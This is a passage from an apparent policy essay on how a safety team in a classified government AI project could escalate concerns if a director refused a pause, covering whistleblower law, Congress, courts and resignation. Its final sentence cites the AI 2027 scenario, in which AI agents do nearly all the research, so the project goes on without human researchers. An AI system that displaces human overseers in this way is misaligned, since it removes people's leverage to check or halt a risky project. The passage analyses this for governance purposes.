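If the director refused the three months, the safety team would have few places to take its concerns, because talking to a reporter about a classified project could be a crime. If the project came under an intelligence agency, a 1998 law would let an employee take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to assess the complaint, and the head of the agency then has seven more to send it to Congress. But the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy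 matters", and the director could say that this covers a dispute over how much risk to accept.

Members of Congress could hold a closed hearing or threaten the project's budget, if they knew about the dispute in time. Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from most of Congress and even the vice president, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project. Judges probably wouldn't intervene, since even in a dispute over buying software the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's view of the risk. The researchers could resign, which would be a serious threat while the project still needed them. In *AI 2027*, AI agents do nearly all the research by the time the committee votes, so the project could continue without the researchers.
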